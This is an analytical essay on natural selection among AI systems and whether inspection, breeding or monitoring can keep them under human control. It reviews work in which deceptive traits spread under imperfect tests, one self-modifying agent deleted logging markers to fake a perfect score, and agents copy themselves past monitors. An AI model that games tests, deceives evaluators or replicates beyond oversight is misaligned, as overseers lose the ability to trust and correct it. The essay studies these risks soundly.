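Their example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, it achieves nothing, because a flipped random switch is still random. If it looks first, it can put the switch at 0 every time, so one bit of measurement removes one bit of uncertainty. The controller then knows the state exactly, and *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* calls such a controller optimal.

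The bound is demanding for unstable systems. If uncertainty about a system's position doubles at each step whatever action the controller takes, the controller needs at least one bit of measurement per step to hold the system in place. Ellen's argument fits this case, since he thinks selection exploits effects that no sensor tracks. But to derive premise 5 from the theorem, someone would have to estimate how fast selection among machine components generates uncertainty that matters, and show that no set of sensors could keep up. Nobody seems to have done either.

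Touchette and Lloyd point out that the theorem also allows the controller to work without looking at the switch, if it can force the switch to 0. Engineers do something similar when they wipe a computer and reinstall its software from a master copy, which removes every variant in the software without anyone having to find it. But the computer also loses anything useful it had learned.

### Rice's theorem and programs that change

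In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out that Rice's theorem, on which Landry relies, applies only to a program's behaviour. An algorithm can still decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem and propose a way around it. Designers would build AI systems only by combining operations from a finite set that they had already proved to be aligned, and would require every system to halt after finitely many steps. The way a system was built would prove it aligned, so nobody would have to judge an arbitrary program.

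Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a proof covers one system at one moment, whereas a general AI would keep rewriting itself. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and asks whether the successor has the same safety status as the original. No algorithm can answer this for every program, provided that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and doesn't turn the program that never outputs anything into a safe one. This is because whether a program keeps its safety status under the rule is itself a property of its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies to it as well.

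He then concludes that no algorithm could tell whether a system *known to be safe now* will stay safe after its next change, but his own example is a counterexample. In it, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and the rule removes the answers to all inputs except zero. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. For some other rules, the question is undecidable even when the present system is known to be safe, but the theorem doesn't establish this for all kinds of self-modification.

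The theorem also doesn't rule out a gatekeeper that lets an AI adopt a change only if it comes with a proof of safety that a simple program can check. If the proofs are sound, no unsafe change gets through, though the gatekeeper will reject some safe changes that nobody can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such methods as sacrificing generality, and concedes that his result doesn't show self-modifying systems to be unsafe. Defending premise 5 would still require a reason why an AI restricted to provable changes couldn't learn enough to maintain itself. It might well be true that it couldn't, since proofs about code establish little about corrosion or a new supplier's faulty chips, but computability theory doesn't settle the question.

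### Perfect copies and learned code

The main objection to premise 5 is that natural selection needs variation, and engineers can make copying errors as rare as they like. One method is a checksum, a short number computed from the contents of a file. The receiver computes it again and rejects the copy if the numbers differ. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly corrupted copy has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of passing. Suppose a system made 10^30 copies, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion a second. Even if random errors corrupted every copy, the expected number that went undetected would be about 10^-47.

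An AI that kept its goals in a separate file could preserve the file as long as it kept its computers running. Today's neural networks have no such file, and a future AI might not have one either.

Ellen doesn't dispute the arithmetic, but he replies that error correction at one level does not protect the level above. Extra copies of data protect against a flipped bit on a disk, and checksums protect a packet crossing a network. But if the packet carries a Trojan horse (a harmful program disguised as a useful one), the checksum only confirms that it arrived intact. Virus scanners detect some Trojan horses but do little about harmful behaviour that a neural network has learned.

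Learned code has no correct original to compare it with. Suppose an AI that runs a factory learns overnight to order parts from a new supplier. Its network should now differ from yesterday's, but a checksum would flag this useful change just as it would a harmful one. Judging the change requires some other standard for what the new code should do, including in situations nobody has encountered. New connections between old components raise the same problem. This reply rules out the checksum as a general answer to premise 5, but it doesn't rule out every form of inspection.

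Ellen also argues that monitoring can't keep pace with what it monitors, because tracking the effects of one piece of code takes many other pieces, whose own effects then need tracking. But inspectors don't need to track every effect. A variant matters to the selection argument only if it leaves more copies, and inspectors can count copies without knowing why they multiplied. In the automated supply chain, an inventory would reveal the surplus controllers. Ellen also raises a harder case, which biologists call exaptation, in which an old part acquires a new use. A component copied without error could begin to promote growth because its surroundings had changed. The inventory would show that the component had become more common, but the inspector would still have to decide whether the plant needed it.

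### A race between growth and inspection

An illustrative model shows how much inspection would have to achieve. Suppose a variant leaves 5% more copies per generation than ordinary components, and inspectors catch and scrap a share c of its copies each generation. Relative to the rest, it then multiplies by

1.05 × (1 − c)

The break-even share is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. The table starts the variant at one component in a million.

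| Share caught per generation | Growth factor | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | Half the population after about 283 generations |
| 3% | 1.0185 | Half the population after about 754 generations |
| 4.8% | About 1 | Its share hardly changes |
| 10% | 0.945 | Its share halves about every 12 generations |

These numbers support the critics more than one might expect. Inspectors can stop the variant from spreading even if they catch only one copy in ten each generation. False alarms make the task only slightly harder. If inspectors mistakenly scrap 2% of the ordinary components, they need to catch about 6.7% of the variant.

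But the calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise the variant. If they never can, it takes over in 283 generations, or about 24 years if a generation lasts a month. Ellen points to backdoors that attackers can plant in neural networks, some of which are infeasible to find even with full access to the network. These show that someone can design changes that inspectors can't catch, but they don't show whether such changes also arise by accident and promote growth when they do.

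Settling the dispute then requires knowing how often uncatchable, faster-growing variants arise. Most new variants die out early by chance. Under the usual assumption that copies are made independently and at random, a single component with a 5% advantage has about a 9% chance of founding a lasting line. If one such uncatchable variant arises every 1,000 generations, the wait for one that lasts averages about 10,700 generations, or nearly 900 years if each generation takes a month. If one arises every generation, the average wait is less than a year. Researchers could release known fast-growing variants into a closed test plant and record how many the inspectors missed. This would measure the catch rate only for kinds of variant the researchers had thought of, while premise 5 depends mainly on kinds they had not.

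The critic who brought up India's cows suggested redundancy, the usual engineering remedy, in which several safeguards would all have to fail at once. Ten independent checks that each miss 10% of variants would together miss one in ten billion. Ellen answered that redundancy suits systems in stable conditions, where designers know what to check for, while learning machinery keeps taking on functions that its designers didn't foresee. In the model's terms, he expects the checks to share blind spots. If one variant in a thousand is of a kind that none of the ten checks can detect, the overall miss rate is about one in a thousand, and adding more checks of the same sort won't lower it.

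Another participant in these discussions pointed out that cancer usually dies with its host, so one person's failed immune system doesn't endanger everyone else. A single worldwide AI would lack this protection. Several separate AIs would have it, but they would also compete with each other, which would give selection more to act on.

### When the test does the selecting

Inspection can also cause selection to favor faults. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs, each of which passes every test in a growing set but fails on the next input. He grants that such a series is unlikely to arise by accident. But when systems are copied based on their test results, any trait that helps a system pass becomes more common, even if that trait is a fault.

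*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this process. Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for how well it scores on an alignment test and one for how much good it really does. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and in the simplest version the children copy their parents' beliefs exactly. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

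The main variable is the correlation, ρ, between a belief's score and its true value. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This gives 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when it is 0.8 and none when it is 1. A correlation of 0.8 would be very good for a test by most standards, but some deceptive beliefs still spread through whole populations at that level, and the number varied from run to run. With no correlation, the average share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25% to about 35%. Relying more heavily on the test scores made populations settle faster but hardly changed their final state.

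In another version, most beliefs came from three clusters, one of which contained harmful beliefs that scored well. When that cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of the final ones were deceptive. The deceptive share started above 10% because the neutral cluster also contained some harmful beliefs that scored well, so the rise was smaller than it looks. When Eicher let beliefs mutate, strong selection raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, while the average true value stayed slightly below zero.

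Eicher then tested several remedies against a common baseline. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs didn't help by itself and lowered the models' true value. Evaluators who became better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining better evaluators, updated questions and mutation worked best. Deception fell by 8.7 points, true value rose, and test scores stayed about the same. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three were necessary.

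The simulation supports part of Ellen's case by showing that repeating an imperfect test doesn't make up for what the test misses. It doesn't test premise 5 itself. In the simulation, a model's success depends entirely on its test score, so no variant can grow by escaping inspection, and the beliefs are pairs of numbers with no neural network behind them. The evaluators also improve only because Eicher programmed them to. It is still unknown whether evaluators in a real contest could improve as fast as the systems they examine.

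### An instinct and a culture

The same critic thought that AI systems might do much of the correcting themselves. An individual AI could have an instinct against pollution, much as people learn in childhood not to soil their surroundings. A society of AIs could have a culture that forbids exploiting the living world. He asked why AIs that valued and protected these restraints couldn't resist the pressure to expand.

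Ellen answered that intelligence works through measurement and abstraction, so it can track only a small part of its machinery's effects on the world, while evolution acts on all of them. More intelligence would mean more components, and so more for selection to act on. Ellen also argued that nothing would select for restraint among self-sufficient machines, and that people would survive only if practically every machine showed it.

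The instinct is vulnerable to this reply, because a machine that loses it no longer spends resources on avoiding pollution and can leave more copies. A culture is different if its members act against offenders. In the model above, such a culture doesn't need near-universal restraint, because catching one offender in ten each generation is enough to make a variant with a 5% advantage decline. But enforcement also takes resources, which machines would save by leaving it to others. Penalties can also favour offenders who are good at hiding. A protective culture would therefore have to reward or compel enforcement as well as restraint, as some human institutions do, though never perfectly.

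The critic's broader complaint was that he saw no argument for impossibility. He thought the problem would be tractable for some minds in some worlds and not for others, and that it would be easy to describe toy worlds in which control succeeds. Ellen replied that critics should first show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machinery to model and correct. This asks too much of them, because premise 5 is a claim about every possible system and its defenders have to support it. The inspection model is already such a toy world, because control succeeds every time at a catch rate of 10%. The inequality therefore has to rest on facts about real machinery and not on logic alone, above all on how often that machinery produces variants that its inspectors can't detect.

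## Natural selection among AI agents, and a market experiment

Substrate-needs convergence concerns machinery that could build its own parts, which nobody has made yet, but software agents are already in use. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools, usually under a system prompt (standing instructions from its operator). People copy agents, alter the copies and drop the ones that do badly, so researchers can study how selection acts on them today.

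### Three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions in 1970:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
- Differential propagation: some variants leave more copies than others.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Hendrycks (2023) adds the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's condition that the trait must be part of the reason its bearers leave more copies. If a company doubles its number of agents because it won a contract unrelated to their traits, selection hasn't favoured those traits.

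AI agents already meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Operators rewrite prompts, merge models and fine-tune them (train them further on narrower data), which creates variation. They build each version from the last, so traits carry over, and they keep the versions that score or sell well. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that auditors also check two things these conditions leave out: whether agents can launch new instances by themselves, and whether they can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud accounts or robots.

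These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks also applies them to languages, musical genres and car designs, which he doesn't think are dangerous. Selection can occur in any population that meets the conditions, but they don't determine which traits will spread or how fast.

### Why competition might favour selfish agents

Hendrycks claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition leaves developers little choice. He also claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

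His story begins with companies that check their agents' work carefully. After months without a correction they stop checking, because checking costs money and their rivals have stopped too. Some companies also give their agents weaker rules. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable. Other companies copy whichever agents perform best. Agents that are awkward to switch off stay in use longer, and agents that only seem useful win customers too. Once agents help build the next generation, people lose influence over its traits as well.

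Hendrycks expects this to happen quickly because evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and software generations can be very short. He also doubts that the usual sources of altruism would protect people. Animals help their kin and others who can return the favour, but advanced AI systems would share little with people and might need nothing from them.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless. Because the definition also covers a great deal of ordinary, useful software, the claim that selection favours selfish AI is easy to show but much less alarming than it sounds. It is alarming only if selection favours agents that deceive people or resist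 being switched off. Hendrycks argues that it does because such agents have more options, but that advantage shrinks if customers, courts or regulators can tell which agents break rules and penalise their owners.

### Dogs, cats and airlines

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that selection will act on AI. But to predict that AI will be selfish, he relies on what blind selection does in the wild, where nobody chooses what survives.

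Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced the opposite of selfishness. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich firmly class present AI as domesticated, like dogs, because GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. They add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

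Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix, where he argues that people under competitive pressure don't select what they would ideally want, so their choices hardly differ from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. Airlines that neglected safety lost customers, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures that helped bankrupt Pan Am.

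The airline example depends on passengers noticing crashes and blaming the airline. If an agent's faults are hard to see, or harm people who aren't its customers, the market may not punish them. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than an aeroplane because it is more opaque and has many more uses. They reply that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes, but they also mention that potato breeders who worked this way often ended up with poisonous varieties.

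Boudry and Friederich have another reason to doubt that AI evolution will resemble evolution in the wild. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so AI lineages are tangled, which they think weakens natural selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* instead describes borrowing as a way to speed up evolution. Bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from unrelated lineages, and an AI system might similarly find and incorporate code that helps it replicate. These views are compatible. Borrowing makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but it also helps successful traits spread faster, and those traits matter more for safety than the lineages they came from.

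### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry renewed the warning in April 2026. They call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that they want AI reproduction to remain under "absolute and complete" central human control.

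Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that this is almost the same distinction as his own between domesticated and feral AI. He also takes the evolutionary threat seriously. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works in computers as well as in living things. He considers the evolutionary threat better supported than instrumental convergence. The two sides therefore agree that feral AI would be dangerous, but disagree about how close it is and how safe breeding is in the meantime.

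Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which seldom reveals rare failures. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it, and a million copies that each do one task a day will produce about one failure a day. This is a sound reason to distrust tests, but it doesn't show that breeding produces selfishness. Selection makes a fault more common only if the fault comes with something that helps the agent spread.

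Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other machines and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, though the ability could allow evolution to begin outside human control. Evolution would also require variation among the copies. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses replicate without any source of variation, so selection has few differences to act on. An AI agent that rewrote its own prompt while copying itself would introduce variation.

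Finally, Müller and colleagues argue from precaution that people should plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. This could justify acting under uncertainty, but it doesn't make an ecosystem of AI agents any more likely.

Deception is a harder problem for breeders, because a selfish agent that understood how people select might behave well during tests and hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is nearly circular, since the agent must already be selfish to hide its selfishness. They add that nobody has explained why deception would build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

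An experiment with digital organisms suggests that no selfish aim is necessary. In Avida, a virtual world of short programs that copy themselves and mutate, the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop the programs from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates levelled off and then rose again. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received inputs found only in the test, so they passed it. They had no aims to conceal, but variants that passed the test and copied quickly elsewhere left more descendants. Ofria noticed the problem, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a breeder, but only after the trait had spread.

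### The Price equation

Selection can also change a trait that nobody is selecting for. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, shows how. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it before turning to his own model of AI systems that design their successors:

change in mean z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + mean of (z′ − z)

Here z is any measurable trait, f is a variant's fitness and f̄ is the population's mean fitness. The covariance measures the effect of selection. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The other term measures how much copying itself changes the trait. In that term, z′ is the average value of the trait among a parent's offspring, and the mean gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

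Suppose that half the agents in a population are terse, with a fitness of 1.2 and an accuracy of 0.1. The other half are thorough, with a fitness of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9. Terse agents are cheaper to run, and nobody checks the answers. Mean fitness is 1 and mean accuracy is 0.50. If copies are exact, the last term is zero and only the covariance matters:

Cov = (0.5 × 1.2 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) − (1 × 0.50) = −0.08

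Terse agents now make up 60% of the population and thorough agents 40%, so mean accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.42 in one generation. It is about 0.19 after five generations and 0.11 after ten. Accuracy falls because it happens to go with a trait that costs money, not because anything in this population rewards wrong answers. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits.

Now suppose that copying is inexact, and that rewriting an agent's prompt raises its accuracy by 0.1 on average. The total change is then −0.08 + 0.10, so mean accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Selection still lowers accuracy, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that it favoured accuracy or did nothing. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs a population in which copying continues but selection doesn't.

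### Twenty agents in a market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that includes such a population. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. Every agent used the same large language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking turned off. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which began as rewritten versions of one short prompt for an arithmetic service.

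In each round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) the agent produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero was bankrupt, and the experimenters replaced it. To make the replacement, they chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation".

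The agents had no information about the payments or bankruptcy. They also had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't plan around the rules. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either.

The neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. This keeps variation and heredity but removes any systematic link between an agent's traits and its number of copies. The covariance in the Price equation is then zero on average, leaving only the effect of rewriting. Some lineages still grow by chance in a population of 20, so Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

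| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The two markets put about equal pressure on agents at the start. An agent with the founders' average accuracy would lose about 215 units a round to fines, after its pay, and one with their average token use would lose 209 to token charges. Either would go bankrupt in the fifth round. Selection could work without making agents profitable, because it needed only differences between them. At the end, the average agent in the token market still lost 60 units a round.

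The agents inherited prompts written in ordinary English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations". Those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

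Accuracy collapsed in the token market because this model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, and it was nearly as high in the neutral condition (0.78). The link therefore came from the model, not the market, and might not hold for other agents. If each agent had a calculator, a charge for tokens could shorten the answers without lowering accuracy. Repeating the experiment with calculators would be a simple test of this explanation.

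### What the neutral condition subtracts

Accuracy also rose in the neutral runs, perhaps because Claude tends to make a prompt more elaborate when it rewrites it, so fines may not account for the whole rise from 37% to 94%. The neutral rise had a p-value of 0.039 on its own, but it was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted for making 12 comparisons (p = 0.117). With only ten runs, this doesn't show that rewriting had no effect, and they say they can't rule out some bias.

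They therefore compared each market's final round with the neutral condition's. Accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower in the token market. These three changes can be attributed to selection, but the rise to 443 tokens in the market with fines can't, because it wasn't clearly different from the neutral condition's 383.

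Comparison with the neutral condition also changes how large the effects look. In the market with fines, accuracy ended 27 percentage points above the neutral condition, less than half of the visible rise of 57. In the token market, it ended 57 points below the neutral condition, about twice the visible fall. These differences are only rough measures of selection, because the conditions didn't replace agents equally often. Rewriting had fewer chances to raise accuracy in the market with fines, which replaced 0.74 agents a round, than in the neutral condition, which replaced two. Selection may therefore have contributed more than 27 points to the rise in the market with fines.

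Vallinder and Hughes had earlier studied cooperation among agents that played a giving game over ten generations. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the study had no neutral condition, so it couldn't rule out a bias in how each generation wrote its strategies. Any future claim that AI agents have evolved a dangerous trait will face the same problem. Researchers can address it by adding a neutral condition in which they copy agents at the same rate but choose the parents at random.

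### Control over copying, and the price of a wrong answer

By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, these agents were completely domesticated, because the experimenters controlled every act of reproduction. Yet the agents bred in one market were wrong nine times out of ten. Controlling reproduction is therefore not enough if people select for the wrong thing. Boudry agrees that the outcome depends on both who controls reproduction and what the selection pressures are. The experiment also gives Müller and colleagues a concrete example of breeding that goes wrong, although a single test would have exposed these agents.

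Pilgrim and colleagues say that the terse agents' behaviour resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes. The agents fit his broad definition because they spread while giving buyers useless answers, but none deceived anyone or resisted removal. The experiment supports his claim that selection can produce harmful traits without anyone intending it, but offers little support for his prediction that those traits will include deception and a drive for power.

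Human choice can therefore produce different traits from blind selection, but only traits that people can observe and are willing to pay for. A rough calculation shows how much checking buyers might need to do. In the final rounds, agents in one market averaged 443 tokens per answer and were right 94% of the time, while those in the other averaged 160 tokens and were right 10% of the time. If tokens cost one unit each, the more accurate agent costs 283 units more and makes 0.84 fewer errors per answer, so it is more profitable only if each error costs its owner more than about 337 units. With fines of 500, buyers would have to check about two thirds of the answers. The pay per answer would also have to be higher, or both agents would go bankrupt.

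Pilgrim and colleagues suggest running a market with both charges as a next step. They note that most real users already pay for tokens or limit them, but that in some fields nobody verifies the answers. Those fields would be good places to look for the same effect outside a laboratory.

### An experiment that could detect escape

The market experiment couldn't test whether agents would go feral, because they had no opportunity to escape human control. The experimenters did all the copying, and only the prompts varied. The agents all used one model and didn't trade or communicate. A test of escape would have to let the agents do the copying themselves.

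Researchers could build an isolated network of simulated machines with play money. Agents would earn money by doing useful tasks and could spend it on a machine to run a copy of themselves with a different prompt, memory or set of tools. Their instructions wouldn't mention copying. Operators would sign the copies they approved, and a monitor would search for and delete unsigned ones. Rana and Singh already recommend signed agents and records of each lineage for real deployments, and the same records would supply the data for this experiment.

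The main measurement would be the loop gain, the average number of further unsigned copies that each unsigned copy starts before its deletion. If each copy tries to start two more and the monitor stops 60% of those before they can run, the gain is 0.8, and a single unsigned copy leads to a chain of about five, including itself, that then dies out. A fairly small loss of detection would be enough for escape. If agents evolve so that the monitor stops only 45%, the gain is 1.1 and the population can grow until it runs out of machines.

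A neutral version of the experiment would show whether selection caused a rise in the gain. Whenever an agent started a copy, the software would replace the copy's prompt, memory and tools with altered versions of those belonging to another agent, chosen at random. Copying would continue, but agents that copied more would no longer pass on more of their own traits. If the gain rose over the generations in the ordinary runs but stayed flat in the neutral ones, selection would be favouring escape, and researchers would have a warning even if the gain was still below 1. If it rose equally in both, the cause would more likely be the way agents alter their copies.

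Some of the runs should let people improve the monitor as they learn, because Boudry and Friederich expect breeders to respond when something goes wrong. Müller and colleagues would be right to worry if the gain kept rising despite those improvements. If the gain stayed well below 1 over many varied generations, Boudry's view that present AI remains domesticated would have passed a serious test. The researchers should also add a few agents built to copy themselves, to check that an escape would show up in the records.

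## AI systems that design their successors

Each rewrite in the market experiment changed an agent's prompt but not the underlying model. An AI that designed its own successor could change everything at once, so the successor might have little in common with it. Harris built his model for this case, in which redesign can change traits far more than selection can.

### A tree of programs

Biologists usually picture evolution as a series of small random steps that later mutations could reverse. Harris replaces these steps with an endlessly branching tree. The original program is the root, each program it might design is a branch, and no path ever returns to an earlier program. Two quantities determine what happens on the tree:

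- Design probabilities give the chance that a certain parent proposes a certain successor. People don't set them, because they follow from the parent's code and the computer that runs it.
- Fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants. They might base it on the program's score at some task or on their own judgement of it.

People therefore can't choose what an AI proposes, only which proposals to run. These programs count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's criterion.

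A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose design A has a fitness of 3, but all its successors have a fitness of 1. Design B and all its successors have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is twice as large as B's. After three, B's is larger, at 3.375 to 3, and it keeps growing while A's stands still. Harris captures this with the lineage exponent, the long-run factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation:

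g = limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows

Here Z(t) is the total size of the lineage after t generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. A child's exponent can't exceed its parent's, because the parent's lineage includes the child's. Any lineage whose exponent is below the root's eventually becomes a negligible share of the population.

### When fitness rises

Nothing so far guarantees that the programs improve. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor is slightly worse than its parent, fitness can fall to zero. Selection can't prevent this because there are no alternatives to select from.

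Harris proves that average fitness reaches its maximum if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. He calls the second condition locking. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies of itself, like an old version of software that a company keeps running unchanged.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 10 and η is 0.1. The elite are the locked programs with a fitness above 9.5. This group multiplies by more than 9.5 each generation, and all its descendants stay in it. The rest of the population can't multiply by more than 9.5. Its members with a fitness of 9.5 or less have too few offspring, and at least a tenth of the offspring of fitter members join the elite, so each fitter member adds at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 to its own group. The elite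 therefore takes over, and the same argument works for any cutoff between 9.5 and 10.

Locked copies end up with almost all the computing power, so a population that reaches maximum fitness has nearly stopped redesigning itself. Under a weaker condition, in which every program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can swing up and down forever. Without an upper bound on fitness, these swings can occur even with locking, because exceptional new designs can repeatedly outgrow everything before them and then produce mostly failures.

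The theorem also concerns shares of the population. Bad programs becoming rarer would be little comfort if a single one could cause a catastrophe.

### Capability plus deception

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it. For example, a deceptive design might score 7 for capability and 3 for deception, while an honest one scores 8 and 0. If each design only copies itself, the deceptive lineage grows 10/8 = 1.25 times as fast per generation. Starting from equal numbers, it is about 9.3 times as large after ten generations and makes up 90% of the population. Average capability has fallen from 7.5 to about 7.1, but the average score the evaluators see has risen from 9 to 9.8.

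Harris's programs can design successors that differ from themselves, so the decline in capability need not last. He assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, which means a design that scores 8 on capability and 3 on deception can appear and beat both of the others. With locking and bounded fitness, both traits reach their maximum, and people would get AI systems that are as good as possible at both their jobs and deception.

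The evaluators in this model never learn or retaliate, and adding a penalty changes the result considerably. If evaluators in the original example only take away the 3 points that deception earned, they must catch more than two thirds of the deceivers before the honest design wins. If they give caught deceivers no computing power at all, catching slightly more than one in five is enough, because catching exactly one in five produces a tie (10 × 0.8 = 8).

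### Replacing the judges with tests

Harris suggests that people reduce selection for deception by allocating computing power according to purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. An AI would then gain nothing by impressing a human judge. He acknowledges that it could still exploit flaws in the task, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

This is a bigger concession than it seems, because his proof applies to any trait that adds to fitness independently of capability. If we replace "deceives the judge" with "exploits a flaw in the test", the same proof shows that selection maximises exploitation.

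*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents modify their own code. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the logging markers that an automatic test used to detect invented tool use. Anyone who trusted the score would have believed that the agent had stopped inventing tool use. An objective test can therefore favour behaviour that misleads people, even when nobody rewards misleading them.

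Tests have some advantages over judges. Researchers can rerun them on new problems and fix flaws they find, and tasks such as formal proofs leave little room to cheat. But these tests mainly measure capability. Nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a successor will accept correction, so selecting successors on checkable tasks would leave that trait to chance or to whatever it happened to correlate with.

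### Faster adaptation, in either direction

Lo and Zhao calculate how much faster evolution becomes when agents direct it. In their model, everyone in a population chooses between two actions, and in each generation only one action, the same for everyone, leads to offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing an action equals the probability that the action succeeds. In their numerical example, that probability suddenly changes from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the right way for the new conditions. The others can adapt by one of three mechanisms:

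- Darwinian: behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other.
- Lamarckian: individuals also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and their offspring inherit the improvement.
- Agent-directed: before learning, agents try out variants of their behaviour and an evaluator picks the best. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half.

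The table gives the average number of generations until only a certain fraction of the initial loss in growth remains.

| Loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |

Most of the time in Darwinian evolution passes while a rare lineage is becoming common. Once the loss has fallen to 10%, it reaches 1% in only 20 more generations.

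The ranking follows partly from the model's assumptions. Agent-directed evolution includes all of the Lamarckian learning and adds a search in which every variant moves in the right direction. Lamarckian evolution has a faster long-run rate than Darwinian only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation, and the example uses 10%. The model also measures speed per generation, and a generation might take longer when agents have more variants to test.

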